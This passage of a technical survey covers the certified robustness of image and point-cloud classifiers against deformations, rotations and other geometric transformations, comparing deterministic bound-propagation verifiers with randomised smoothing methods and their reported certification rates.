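| True minimum, γ = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The proof for the paper's toy network requires a difference above 0.125, so it succeeds only in the third row. Linear bounds helped a lot with rotation, but on their own they give no improvement here because the pixels no longer share a parameter. Each pixel has its own v and w, and only the smoothness limit relates them to its neighbours' values.

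These linear bounds are simpler to compute than DeepG's. Subtracting a plane from the pixel's value leaves an expression of the same form, A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, so its minimum is again at a corner. A plane that lies below the pixel's value at the nine points of the earlier example is therefore below it everywhere in the square. Each bound can be computed with one small linear program, without DeepG's search for the worst violation.

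### Verifiers that can use the constraints

Plain interval propagation can use the ranges but not the smoothness limits, because it doesn't track how inputs are related. Ruoss and colleagues added the limits to three verifiers that can use them. DeepPoly normally minimises its linear expression in the pixels by setting each pixel to one end of its range. With smoothness limits, it must solve a linear program whose variables include all the displacements. For an MNIST image, 1,512 pairs of adjacent pixels each have two limits, one for each direction.

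A mixed-integer verifier accepts the same constraints directly. So does k-ReLU, a verifier that relaxes several ReLUs jointly.

Without smoothness limits, the mixed-integer verifier is complete for greyscale images, given enough time, because it encodes both the input set and the network exactly. With smoothness limits, the planes make the input set slightly too large, so a failed proof no longer means that an adversarial deformation exists.

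### Certified rates with and without smoothness

The main experiment used 100 test images from each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per image for the mixed-integer verifier. The first MNIST network in the table was trained on vector-field attacks with δ = 0.5, and the others were trained with DiffAI against pixel noise. Each cell gives the certified rate (%) for DeepPoly, then for the mixed-integer verifier.

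| Network | δ | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, attack-trained | 0.3 | 51 / 97 | 78 / 98 | 91 / 99 | 92 / 98 |
| MNIST, small, attack-trained | 0.4 | 6 / 89 | 40 / 91 | 75 / 98 | 77 / 99 |
| MNIST, small, attack-trained | 0.5 | 0 / 76 | 7 / 85 | 32 / 88 | 35 / 89 |
| MNIST, small, DiffAI | 0.5 | 40 / 50 | 44 / 69 | 44 / 91 | 44 / 92 |
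| MNIST, large, DiffAI | 0.5 | 36 / 62 | 37 / 79 | 37 / 89 | 37 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 0.3 | 40 / 47 | 45 / 56 | 50 / 70 | 53 / 71 |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 0.5 | 20 / 32 | 23 / 47 | 27 / 53 | 27 / 53 |
| CIFAR-10, medium, DiffAI | 0.5 | 29 / 34 | 30 / 42 | 31 / 47 | 33 / 48 |

For the attack-trained network at δ = 0.5 with no smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified none of the images and the mixed-integer verifier certified 76 per cent. Both used the same input set, which was exact, so the whole difference comes from DeepPoly's relaxation of the ReLUs.

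A smaller γ raises the rate partly because it allows fewer deformations. With γ = 0.001, displacements at opposite corners of an MNIST image, 54 steps apart, can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction. The results in the last column are therefore close to certificates for rigid shifts of up to half a pixel. With γ = 0.1, a displacement can change from −0.5 to 0.5 over ten pixels, which allows visible bending.

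The CIFAR-10 certification rates must exclude at least some misclassified images from the denominator, because the small network has an accuracy of only 42.6 per cent, yet its rate in one test was 71 per cent. The same applies to a larger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet with 108,000 neurons and an accuracy of 27.7 per cent. At δ = 0.4, the mixed-integer verifier certified 87 per cent without a smoothness limit and 89 per cent with γ = 0.1. If these are shares of the correctly classified images, they amount to roughly a quarter of all images.

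Requiring deformations to be smooth makes verification slower. For the small CIFAR-10 network at δ = 0.4, the smoothness limit γ = 0.1 raised DeepPoly's time per image from 0.2 to 95 seconds and its certified rate from 31 to 32 per cent. On the ResNet, the mixed-integer verifier's average time rose from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

Certified rates also fall quickly as δ grows. For the small DiffAI network on MNIST, with no smoothness limit, the mixed-integer verifier certified 91 per cent of images at δ = 0.3, 15 per cent at 0.7 and 5 per cent at 0.9. Measuring displacement by straight-line distance, which gives the smaller disc, raised the rate at 0.9 only to 13 per cent.

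### Local bending and global rotation

A vector field can bend one stroke of a digit or move a single patch without moving the rest of the image, which rotation, shifting and scaling cannot do. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that flow-based attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions instead of transforming the whole shape.

The displacement limit, however, excludes all but the smallest rotations. Turning a 28 × 28 image by θ moves a corner pixel's preimage by up to 13.5(sin θ + 1 − cos θ) pixels along one axis, which reaches the half-pixel limit at about 2 degrees. At 30 degrees, a range DeepG handles on MNIST, the displacement is about 8.6 pixels. Enlarging the image by about 3.8 per cent also reaches the limit.

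Ruoss and colleagues recommend the specialised methods for rotation, saying that it also needs a large γ because of a singularity at the centre. But under rotation, adjacent displacements differ by the same amount everywhere, at most sin θ in either direction. For 2 degrees that is 0.035, well within γ = 0.1, so the obstacle at small angles is the displacement limit. They also suggest a combination, which they did not test, in which DeepG would take their pixel ranges as input and rotate an image that a vector field has already deformed.

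### A limit on the whole field

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) certifies classifiers against vector-field deformations, using the probabilistic approach that Fischer, Baader and Vechev applied to other transformations. The guarantee covers a classifier that averages the network's answers over randomly deformed copies of an image, and does not extend to the original network. The paper reports certified rates of 90 per cent on MNIST and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels.

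That radius limits the square root of the sum of all the squared displacements, whereas δ limits each pixel's displacement separately, so the two are not comparable. One pixel may move by 2 if all the others stay still, but shifting a whole 32 × 32 image by d gives a total of 32d, so the certificate covers uniform shifts of only about 0.06 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only imperceptible deformations, which they attribute to the number of dimensions.

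Their alternative makes each field smooth by describing it as a sum of a few slowly varying cosine waves, with eight coefficients in place of 2,048 displacements. This allows visible ripples and stretches. They certified 90 per cent of MNIST images and 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2 in the coefficients. Unlike δ, this radius has no simple meaning in pixels, and they illustrate it with sample images.

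## Certificates from randomly sampled transformations, and interpolation error

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by vote. It makes many copies of the image, transforms each by a randomly drawn parameter value, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, no transformation within a computable range can change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for random noise added to the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended it to transformation parameters in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

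As with *DeformRS*, the certificate covers only the voting classifier. The network itself may still misclassify some rotated images within the certified range, as long as it classifies enough of the other copies correctly.

### How far a rotation can move the vote

Suppose the program draws rotation angles from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the network answers c with probability p. If someone has already rotated the input by γ, each copy's total rotation is γ plus the random angle, so the bell curve of total angles slides along by γ. The loss is greatest when the network answers c at every angle on one side of a threshold and at none on the other, and the curve slides towards the bad side. Even then, the probability of c is at least

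Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |γ|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as |γ| < σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 30 degrees and p = 0.9, the range is 38 degrees. A rotation of 20 degrees could lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.73, but c would still win.

The program has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence limit. In one of their MNIST tests, Fischer and colleagues drew 200 rotated copies per image. At the confidence level they used for this step, the lower limit on p is 0.973 even when all 200 copies get the same label, which caps the certified range at about 58 degrees. With 50 copies, the cap is about 38 degrees. If the sample does not establish which class is most likely, the classifier abstains.

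### Why two rotations do not make one

The argument relies on the assumption that rotating by γ and then by β gives the same image as rotating once by γ + β, which fails when pixel values are interpolated. For example, shifting the four-pixel row (0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbouring values, giving (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), but a single shift by one pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25), with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of √0.375, or about 0.61.

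Fischer and colleagues tested what happens when interpolation error is ignored. They computed the supposedly safe range of rotations for 30 CIFAR-10 images and then tried random rotations within it. The vote changed for 14 images. They found one such violation on ImageNet and none on MNIST. In a second CIFAR-10 test, with the corners of each image blacked out, they found violations for ten images. These violations all disappeared when they replaced the two successive rotations with a single combined one, so interpolation was the cause.

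The uncorrected vote offers no proof of robustness, but it is still a useful defence. It raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 26 to 85 per cent under the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees.

### A vote inside a vote

To repair the proof, Fischer and colleagues look for a number E that bounds the Euclidean distance between the twice-rotated image and the once-rotated one. They then replace the network's answer on each rotated copy with a second, inner vote over many versions of that copy with random pixel noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's result guarantees that the inner vote stays the same if the image changes by less than the vote's certified radius. If that radius is at least E, the inner vote gives the same answer for both images, and the argument about sliding the bell curve works again.

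The inner vote tolerates an error of E only if the network gives the winning class with probability at least Φ(E/s), where s is the standard deviation of the pixel noise. For a given s, a larger E therefore requires a higher probability. For MNIST, E was 0.45 and s was 0.25, which requires a probability of 0.964. For ImageNet, E was 1.20 and s was 0.5, so the network must reach 0.992 under noise whose standard deviation is half the full brightness range. Fischer and colleagues reduce E by blurring each image slightly and blacking out its corners before classification. These steps become part of the classifier, so they do not weaken the guarantee.

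The method estimates E by drawing random values of β and using interval arithmetic to bound the error for each one over every γ the attacker may choose. One version computes a single E from training images and then measures how many images in a sample it covers. The table gives rotation results for this version as percentages of test images, with 99 per cent confidence in each certificate. E covers at least 99 per cent of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 97 per cent of images from the other datasets.

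| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Certified, 0° | Certified, 10° | Certified, 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 25 | 351 |
| Restricted ImageNet (10 classes) | 78 | 74 | 72 | 61 | 101 |
| ImageNet | 38 | 23 | 19 | 9 | 101 |

Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 occurs at 0 degrees, with no rotation, because the two votes must already be decisive there. Nesting the sampling increases the running time, since each MNIST certificate takes 200 outer samples with 10,000 inner samples each, or two million runs of the network.

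The guarantees in the two ImageNet rows formally cover only random attacks, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge. Interval arithmetic took too long on large images, so they replaced the maximum error over all γ with the largest error among ten random values. The table uses corrected figures because the version published at NeurIPS contained an implementation error, which Weber and Li, two of the TSS researchers, pointed out.

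### Certifying an image that someone has already rotated

If a network's prediction is constant within distance r of a perturbed image, and the original image lies within that distance, then both have the same class. A norm-ball certificate computed on the perturbed image therefore also covers the original. This does not hold for rotation, because rotating a rotated image back does not restore the original, so a certificate for the received image does not cover the original. DeepG and the other deterministic methods start from the original, which is available for a test set but not for a camera in use.

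A third version of the method by Fischer and colleagues uses only the received image to compute an interval for every pixel of the unknown original. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and one original pixel contributed to it with weight 0.8. The other three original pixels contributed between 0 and 0.2 in total, so its value was between 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.9/0.8, which the method cuts to 1. The weights depend on the unknown angle, so the method takes the widest interval over the allowed angles. It then intersects the intervals from all the received pixels that could involve the same original pixel, and repeats the calculation with the narrower intervals.

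For 81 per cent of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, this version proved that the vote matched the vote on the original. It did the same for 59 per cent of digits shifted by up to one pixel. It fails on ImageNet, where the intervals lead to an E of around 40, far above the 2 or less that Fischer and colleagues consider manageable.

### Transformations that need no correction

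*TSS*, by Li, Weber and colleagues, separates transformations that combine exactly from those that do not. Gaussian blurs combine exactly: two in succession equal one blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii, so radii of 3 and 4 pixels combine into a radius of 5. (The rule is only approximate for kernels sampled at whole pixels.) Changes of brightness and contrast also combine into a single change of the same kind, but the proof has to account for the contrast factor rescaling the brightness term.

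An attacker can only add blur, never remove it, which makes an exponential distribution a better choice than a normal one. Suppose the random α values have mean m. An extra blur of α can multiply the probability of a wrong answer by at most exp(α/m), so the vote is safe if

(1 − p) · exp(α/m) < 1/2.

With m = 10, p must be above 0.986 to certify every α up to 36. At equal variance, the exponential distribution gave a larger average certified range than the two alternatives Li and colleagues tried.

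These rules depend on details at the limits of the image. Clipping breaks the rule for brightness. If the program clips values at 1, raising a pixel from 0.8 by 0.4 and then lowering it by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues therefore leave clipping out, so their brightness certificates do not cover photographs in which bright areas saturate.

They also place whole-pixel shifts in this group if reflection fills the gap at the edge, which is not quite right as described. Shifting (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) one pixel right and then one pixel left loses the 0.4, and reflection replaces it with 0.2 or 0.3. The rule holds for wrap-around padding. For other padding, one can enumerate the shifts.

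### Rotation and scaling in TSS

For rotation and scaling, TSS avoids the composition problem by having the voting classifier add only pixel noise, not random rotations. To certify a range of angles, the program rotates the original image to each angle on a grid and computes the radius within which the vote on that rotated image cannot change. If every image between two grid angles lies within the radius of a neighbouring grid image, the whole range is certified.

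Shifting the four-pixel row by s pixels, for s between 0 and 1, gives (0, 1 − s, s, 0), which is √2 · s from the unshifted row. With grid points only at 0 and 1, the farthest image is 0.71 from the nearest grid image. With a spacing of 0.1, it is 0.07 away. A finer grid can make this distance arbitrarily small, but no amount of computation can remove the 0.61 in the earlier example, because it is a real difference between two images. With a smaller distance, the classifier needs less noise and so loses less accuracy. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Li and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Fischer and colleagues used between 0.18 and 0.3.

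Finding the largest distance again requires a Lipschitz constant. TSS places a finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring coarse grid angles and measures the squared distances there. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance is at most the average of its two end values plus the Lipschitz constant times half the gap. TSS needs to take a vote only at the coarse angles. For CIFAR-10 rotation, one setting had 556 coarse angles with 200 fine ones in each interval, and computing the distance bound took under 2 seconds. Blacking out everything beyond the largest centred circle makes the padding rule irrelevant.

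The next table gives results for 500 test images per dataset, as percentages of all images. Each certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.1 per cent. The attack column gives the voting classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

| Transformation | Dataset | Accuracy on unchanged images | Under attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, α up to 36 | ImageNet | 59.2 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 46 |
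| Contrast 40%, brightness 40% | ImageNet | 72.2 | 68.4 | 61.4 | 326 |
| Rotation 50° | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 20 |
| Rotation 10° | CIFAR-10 | 83.2 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 53 |
| Rotation 30° | CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 141 |
| Rotation 30° | ImageNet | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 2,358 |
| Scaling 30% | ImageNet | 50.8 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 1,201 |
| Rotation 30°, brightness 20% | ImageNet | 45.8 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 2,476 |

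Fischer and colleagues certified 22 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, using an error bound computed separately for each image. Li and colleagues certified 63.6 per cent, though part of the gain may come from training their networks to answer consistently under noise.

The ImageNet rotation result is the first in this line of work to cover every angle in the range, but it comes with a large loss of accuracy. An ordinary network correctly classified 74.4 per cent of the unchanged images, and 37.0 per cent under the same attacks. The voting classifier was 28 points less accurate on unchanged images and about equally accurate under attack, but it also provides a proof of robustness. For scaling, the ordinary network was more accurate than the voting classifier even under attack, at 49.8 per cent.

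### Later extensions

Neither method handles every transformation. Fischer and colleagues note that a rotation combined with a shift does not follow their addition rule. *GSmooth* (2022) addresses transformations that have no simple rule for combining them, which it describes as ones neither earlier method can handle. *COMMIT* (2024) applies the grid and distance bound to vehicle detectors that combine several sensors, for cases where the vehicle turns or moves along the road. Other researchers have used smoothing for point clouds, camera motion and the latent spaces of generative models.

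Another line of work reduces the number of samples. TSS already stops sampling at an angle once the lower confidence limit is high enough, and abandons the image as soon as one angle fails. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences to choose the number of samples for each input. These sequences stay valid no matter when sampling stops.

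### Smoothing compared with deterministic bounds

Numerical error aside, a deterministic method issues only valid certificates, but smoothing can issue a false one if the sampling is unlucky. At a failure probability of 1 per cent each, a thousand certificates could include about ten false ones, and at TSS's 0.1 per cent, about one. More samples can make the probability very small, but some users will not accept any risk of a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues, who built Super-DeepG with runway detection for landing aircraft in mind, set smoothing aside because it cannot provide deterministic guarantees.

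Smoothing's main advantage is that it can handle larger networks and images. TSS certifies ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 ImageNet images with 1,000 classes, while Super-DeepG's largest test was on TinyImageNet, which has fewer classes and much smaller images. On small images, the gap in certified accuracy has mostly closed. When Li and colleagues gave DeepG about 1,000 seconds per image, it certified 62.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 70.6 per cent for TSS. Super-DeepG has since reached 65 per cent in a few seconds, though on a different network from TSS.

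The extra computation also comes at a different time. After a deterministic proof, the network runs once per image, as before. A voting classifier needs many runs for every prediction. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number for certification at tens or hundreds of thousands. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer, but Fischer and colleagues' uncorrected vote still took 1,000 copies and about 5 seconds per ImageNet picture, which is far too slow for a car's camera. *COMMIT* describes prediction after deployment as efficient, while the 2024 paper on sampling describes the time needed for prediction and certification as smoothing's main weakness. The second view seems more accurate for anything that must respond in real time.

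Bound propagation requires the network's weights and a linear bound for each kind of layer, while smoothing requires only the network's outputs. In principle, smoothing therefore works on any architecture, and even on a remote service. But the network must also be accurate on noisy copies of its input, and ordinary networks usually are not. Li and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every network they certified, which requires access that a remote service does not offer.

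## Rotating and deforming point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space. Laser scanners (LiDAR) on self-driving cars produce point clouds by measuring the distance to whatever each pulse of light hits. To rotate a point cloud, a program multiplies each point's coordinates by a rotation matrix. A point cloud has no pixel grid to fill, so rotating it involves no interpolation, padding or kinks. The transformation is therefore much easier to bound than for images, but the network is harder to verify.

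### PointNet

Most certification work on point clouds uses PointNet. For a point cloud X, it computes

f(X) = ρ(max φ(x)),

in the notation of *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025). The small network φ runs on every point x separately, with the same weights each time, and produces a list of features. The program takes the largest value of each feature over all the points, and a second network ρ turns these maxima into class scores. The order of the points makes no difference, because it does not affect a maximum.

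Point cloud classifiers are harder to verify than image classifiers for three reasons. An object can turn about three axes, so full rotation has three parameters. The network takes a maximum over every point in the cloud, whereas pooling layers in image networks usually compare only a few values. The original PointNet also contains T-Nets, alignment modules that compute a matrix from the point cloud and multiply the points by it. The matrix and the points both depend on the rotation angle, which makes their product hard to bound.

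In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. They left out the networks' T-Nets, although these improve accuracy, because verifiers based on linear bounds cannot handle them efficiently.

### Carrying DeepG over to points

DeepG depends on how fast each output of a transformation can change. For points, Lorenz and colleagues supply the Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives with respect to the transformation parameters and the point's coordinates. Their version, DeepG3D, keeps the same sampling, linear program and search for the worst violation. All four transformations below leave the height z unchanged.

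| Transformation | New x | New y | Derivative of new x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | x cos θ − y sin θ | x sin θ + y cos θ | −x sin θ − y cos θ |
| Shearing by θ₁ and θ₂ | x + θ₁z | y + θ₂z | z for θ₁, 0 for θ₂ |
| Twisting by θ | x cos(θz) − y sin(θz) | x sin(θz) + y cos(θz) | −z(x sin(θz) + y cos(θz)) |
| Tapering by θ₁ and θ₂ | sx, with s = 1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z | sy | θ₁zx for θ₁, zx for θ₂ |

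Twisting is a rotation whose angle grows with height, and tapering widens an object towards one end.

### A bound from Taylor's theorem

DeepG3D still solves an optimisation problem for every coordinate. The second method in 3DCertify, Taylor3D, replaces this with a formula. Take one coordinate of a rotated point,

f(θ) = x cos θ − y sin θ,

on an interval with centre t and half-width r. Differentiating twice gives −x cos θ + y sin θ, which is −f(θ). Taylor's theorem then gives

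f(θ) = f(t) − (x sin t + y cos t)(θ − t) + R, where R = −½ f(ξ)(θ − t)²

for some angle ξ between t and θ. The first two terms form a straight line, so a sound linear bound needs only a lower and an upper limit on the remainder R. Since f(ξ) is a coordinate of the rotated point, it cannot exceed the point's distance from the axis, √(x² + y²). Therefore

|R| ≤ ½ r² √(x² + y²).

For a point within distance 1 of the axis and an interval 2 degrees wide, this is at most 0.00015.

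Taylor3D computes the limits on R with interval arithmetic. Suppose x = 0.6, y = 0.3, and θ runs from −0.1 to 0.1 radians, which is about 6 degrees either way. The line is 0.6 − 0.3θ. Interval arithmetic puts f(ξ) between 0.567 and 0.630 and (θ − t)² between 0 and 0.01, so R lies between −0.0032 and 0. The bounds are

0.5968 − 0.3θ ≤ f(θ) ≤ 0.6 − 0.3θ.

The upper and lower lines are 0.0032 apart, while a constant interval for the same coordinate is 0.06 wide. DeepG3D could hardly improve on these lines. The upper line touches the curve at the centre, so no sound upper line can be lower there, and the best lower line would be only about 0.0002 higher than this one at that point.

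The formula gives very loose bounds when the range of angles is wide. For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, the remainder limits are −2.47 and 1.23. The bounds are therefore 3.7 apart, although the coordinate only varies between −1 and 1.41, a range of 2.41.

The method works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives, and for any composition of such transformations. The pixel-value function of an interpolated image does not qualify, because it has kinks. If a transformation has several parameters, the remainder has one term for each pair of them.

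### Certified rotations

Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects from ModelNet40, a dataset with 40 categories such as tables and aeroplanes, using 64 points per object. Preprocessing centres each cloud and scales it to fit a unit sphere, so shifting or enlarging the object changes nothing and needs no proof. They split rotations into pieces of 2 degrees along each axis and passed the bounds to DeepPoly. Rates are percentages of the correctly classified objects. The implicit splitting baseline is the method from Semantify-NN.

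| Axes | Range each way | Pieces | Intervals | Implicit splitting | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 20° | 20 | 70.7 | 84.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Vertical | 60° | 60 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Two | 5° | 25 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Two | 10° | 100 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Three | 2° | 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| Three | 5° | 125 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

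All these rates are multiples of 1/92, so the network apparently classified 92 of the 100 objects correctly. The preprocessing also rotates each object by a random angle about the vertical axis, which probably helps explain why rotation about that axis is so much easier to certify.

Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack by Zhao and colleagues (2020) that succeeded 95 per cent of the time with three-axis rotations of at most 2.81 degrees. No verifier could certify many objects against such rotations on the network that Zhao and colleagues attacked. The network in the table must be considerably more robust, since more than half of the objects are certified at 5 degrees.

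### Other deformations, and the time they take

The next table gives results for other deformations. The times cover only the computation of the bounds.

| Transformation | Range each way | Certified, Taylor3D (%) | Certified, DeepG3D (%) | Taylor3D (ms) | DeepG3D (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing | 0.02 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.07 | 230 |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 0.07 | 228 |
| Tapering | 0.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0.47 | 232 |
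| Twisting | 10° | 76.1 | 76.1 | 0.70 | 209 |
| Twisting | 20° | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.64 | 211 |
| Twisting and rotation | 20°, 1° | 7.6 | 16.3 | 3.21 | 515 |
| Twisting, tapering and rotation | 10°, 0.1, 1° | 20.7 | 20.7 | 64 | 32,216 |

These runs evidently did not split the parameter box. In the same set of tests, Taylor3D certified only 8.7 per cent of objects for three-axis rotations of 1.5 degrees, compared with 69.6 per cent for 2 degrees with eight pieces.

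Shearing is linear in its parameters, so its bounds are exact. The drop from 93.5 to 70.7 per cent must therefore come from real misclassifications or from bounds that become loose inside the network.

Lorenz and colleagues suggest that Taylor3D is fast enough for real-time use. It can bound the coordinates of 300,000 points in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for DeepG3D. However, with a typical setting, the verifier took 76 seconds for one piece of the parameter box on a 64-point cloud. At that rate, 60 pieces would take over an hour per object, and saving a fraction of a second on the bounds would barely change the total. The saving matters when several transformations are combined, because DeepG3D can then take a minute to compute the bounds.

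### Bounding the maximum over many points

For the maximum of several inputs, DeepPoly uses one of the inputs as the lower bound and the largest of their upper limits as the upper bound. This upper bound is a constant, so it does not depend on the rotation angle. For example, if x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and y is the larger of the two, DeepPoly's bounds are x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.

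3DCertify first checks whether one input always exceeds the others, in which case the maximum is simply that input. Otherwise it computes the convex hull of the cases "x₁ is larger" and "x₂ is larger". In the example, the hull gives two new upper bounds:

y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

DeepPoly can use only one of the two upper bounds, so 3DCertify keeps the one with the lower maximum. This is the second bound, which has a maximum of 1, compared with 1.25 for the first. The average upper bound over the range of x₂ falls from 1 to 0.625.

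The time to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify divides the points into small groups, takes the maximum in each group, and takes the maximum of the results. In a test on 64 points, groups of 4, 8 and 12 gave the same certified rate but took 56, 76 and 119 seconds. The table compares both methods on larger clouds, for rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, without splitting.

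| Points | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's maximum (%) | 95.1 | 91.3 | 51.1 | 28.1 |
| 3DCertify's maximum (%) | 97.5 | 93.5 | 66.7 | 37.1 |

A later method does without the convex hull. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the input with the highest upper limit, say xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, and the second-highest upper limit uⱼ. Unless xᵢ is always the largest input, their bound is

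y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the example, this is again 0.25 + 0.75x₂. Their tool, MaxLin, was tested on PointNets with 64-point inputs, where each point could move independently by up to 0.005. It certified 47.7 per cent of objects in 37 seconds each, while 3DCertify certified 40.7 per cent in 96 seconds each. With 256 points, both certified 4.5 per cent. The test did not include rotation.

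Training can compensate for loose bounds on the maximum. When Lorenz and colleagues allowed each point to move by up to 0.01, they certified no objects on an ordinarily trained 64-point network, but 91.4 per cent on one trained with interval bounds. Interval training lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 77.6 per cent. It worked even with 2,048 points, where accuracy was 77.4 per cent and 94.9 per cent of objects were certified.

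### Labelling the parts of an object

In part segmentation, the network labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as an aeroplane's wing. PointNet does this by attaching the global maxima to each point's features and running another small network on the result. On the ShapeNet-Part dataset with 64 points, Taylor3D certified 95.6 per cent of the correctly labelled points for rotations of up to 10 degrees about the vertical axis, while intervals certified 32.2 per cent. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 5 degrees, 3DCertify certified 95.5 per cent.

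### Smoothing without interpolation error

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) can certify rotation about a fixed axis, shearing and twisting with a single vote over random parameter values. One vote is enough because two successive transformations of the same kind move the points exactly as one combined transformation would. This does not hold for image rotations, so Fischer and colleagues had to add a second vote.

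Rotations about different axes need another approach, because their angles do not simply add when the rotations are combined. For these, TPC adds random noise to the coordinates and takes a vote at each rotation on a grid, as TSS does for images. The grid has three dimensions, two for the axis and one for the angle. Any rotation differs from the nearest grid rotation by a single rotation of some angle θ′, in radians, which moves the cloud by a Euclidean distance of at most θ′‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the points' squared distances from the origin. For 64 points in a unit sphere, ‖X‖ is at most 8, so a one-degree difference moves the cloud by at most 0.14. The vote at the grid rotation must be decisive enough to cover that distance.

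The table covers networks that take 64 points as input, tested on random subsets of the ModelNet40 test set. Misclassified objects count as not certified. TPC's certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence. Chu and colleagues derived the 3DCertify figures from the published rates.

| Transformation | Range | 3DCertify | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | 60° | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Rotation, vertical axis | 180° | – | 81.3 |
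| Rotation, three axes | 5° each | 49.6 | 69.2 |
| Rotation, any single axis | 15° | – | 55.5 |
| Shearing | 0.03 | 59.8 | 83.4 |
| Twisting | 20° | 20.3 | 83.8 |
| Tapering | 0.2 | 23.9 | 76.5 |

The gap for twisting is the paper's headline result, but 3DCertify was run there without splitting the parameter range, which is easy to do with only one parameter. The three-axis rotation result is better evidence for TPC, because 3DCertify split the range into 125 pieces and still certified about 20 percentage points less. For shearing, 3DCertify covers a square of parameters that is larger than TPC's disc. TPC still has an advantage, because it also certified 82.2 per cent for a disc of radius 0.1, which contains that square.

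Smoothing does better on larger clouds. For 3-degree rotations about the vertical axis at 1,024 points, TPC certified 90.5 per cent of objects and 3DCertify certified 32.3 per cent. TPC also works on CurveNet, a more complex network, where it certified 86.2 per cent of objects for twists of up to 180 degrees. 3DCertify does better when every point can move independently by up to 0.01. At 256 points, it certified 67.0 per cent of objects against TPC's 47.0 per cent.

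Chu and colleagues report times of 3 to 11 milliseconds per cloud. A full certificate for general rotation takes 10,000 samples at every grid point, so these times are very unlikely to include one.

### Networks that ignore rotation by design

A rotation certificate is unnecessary if the network's output cannot depend on the rotation. *Triangle-Net* (2020) gives the basic argument. If R is a rotation and t a shift, then

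‖(Rx₁ + t) − (Rx₂ + t)‖ = ‖R(x₁ − x₂)‖ = ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

so the distance between two points stays the same, and so do the angles between lines that join them. A network that receives only such distances and angles gives the same answer at every orientation. One run on the original cloud then settles the question for all three axes and all angles, apart from rounding errors.

Other designs achieve rotation invariance differently. Poulenard, Ponty and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Rotation-invariant Point CNN with Spherical Harmonics Kernels*, build it into each layer. *Vector Neurons* (2021) uses equivariant layers, whose features rotate with the input, and a later pooling step can remove the rotation. A third approach rotates each cloud so that its principal axes, the directions in which its points are most spread out, line up with the coordinate axes. *S3I-PointHop* (2023) notes that this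 alignment can be ambiguous. For example, an axis has no natural front end, so the method needs a consistent rule for choosing one.

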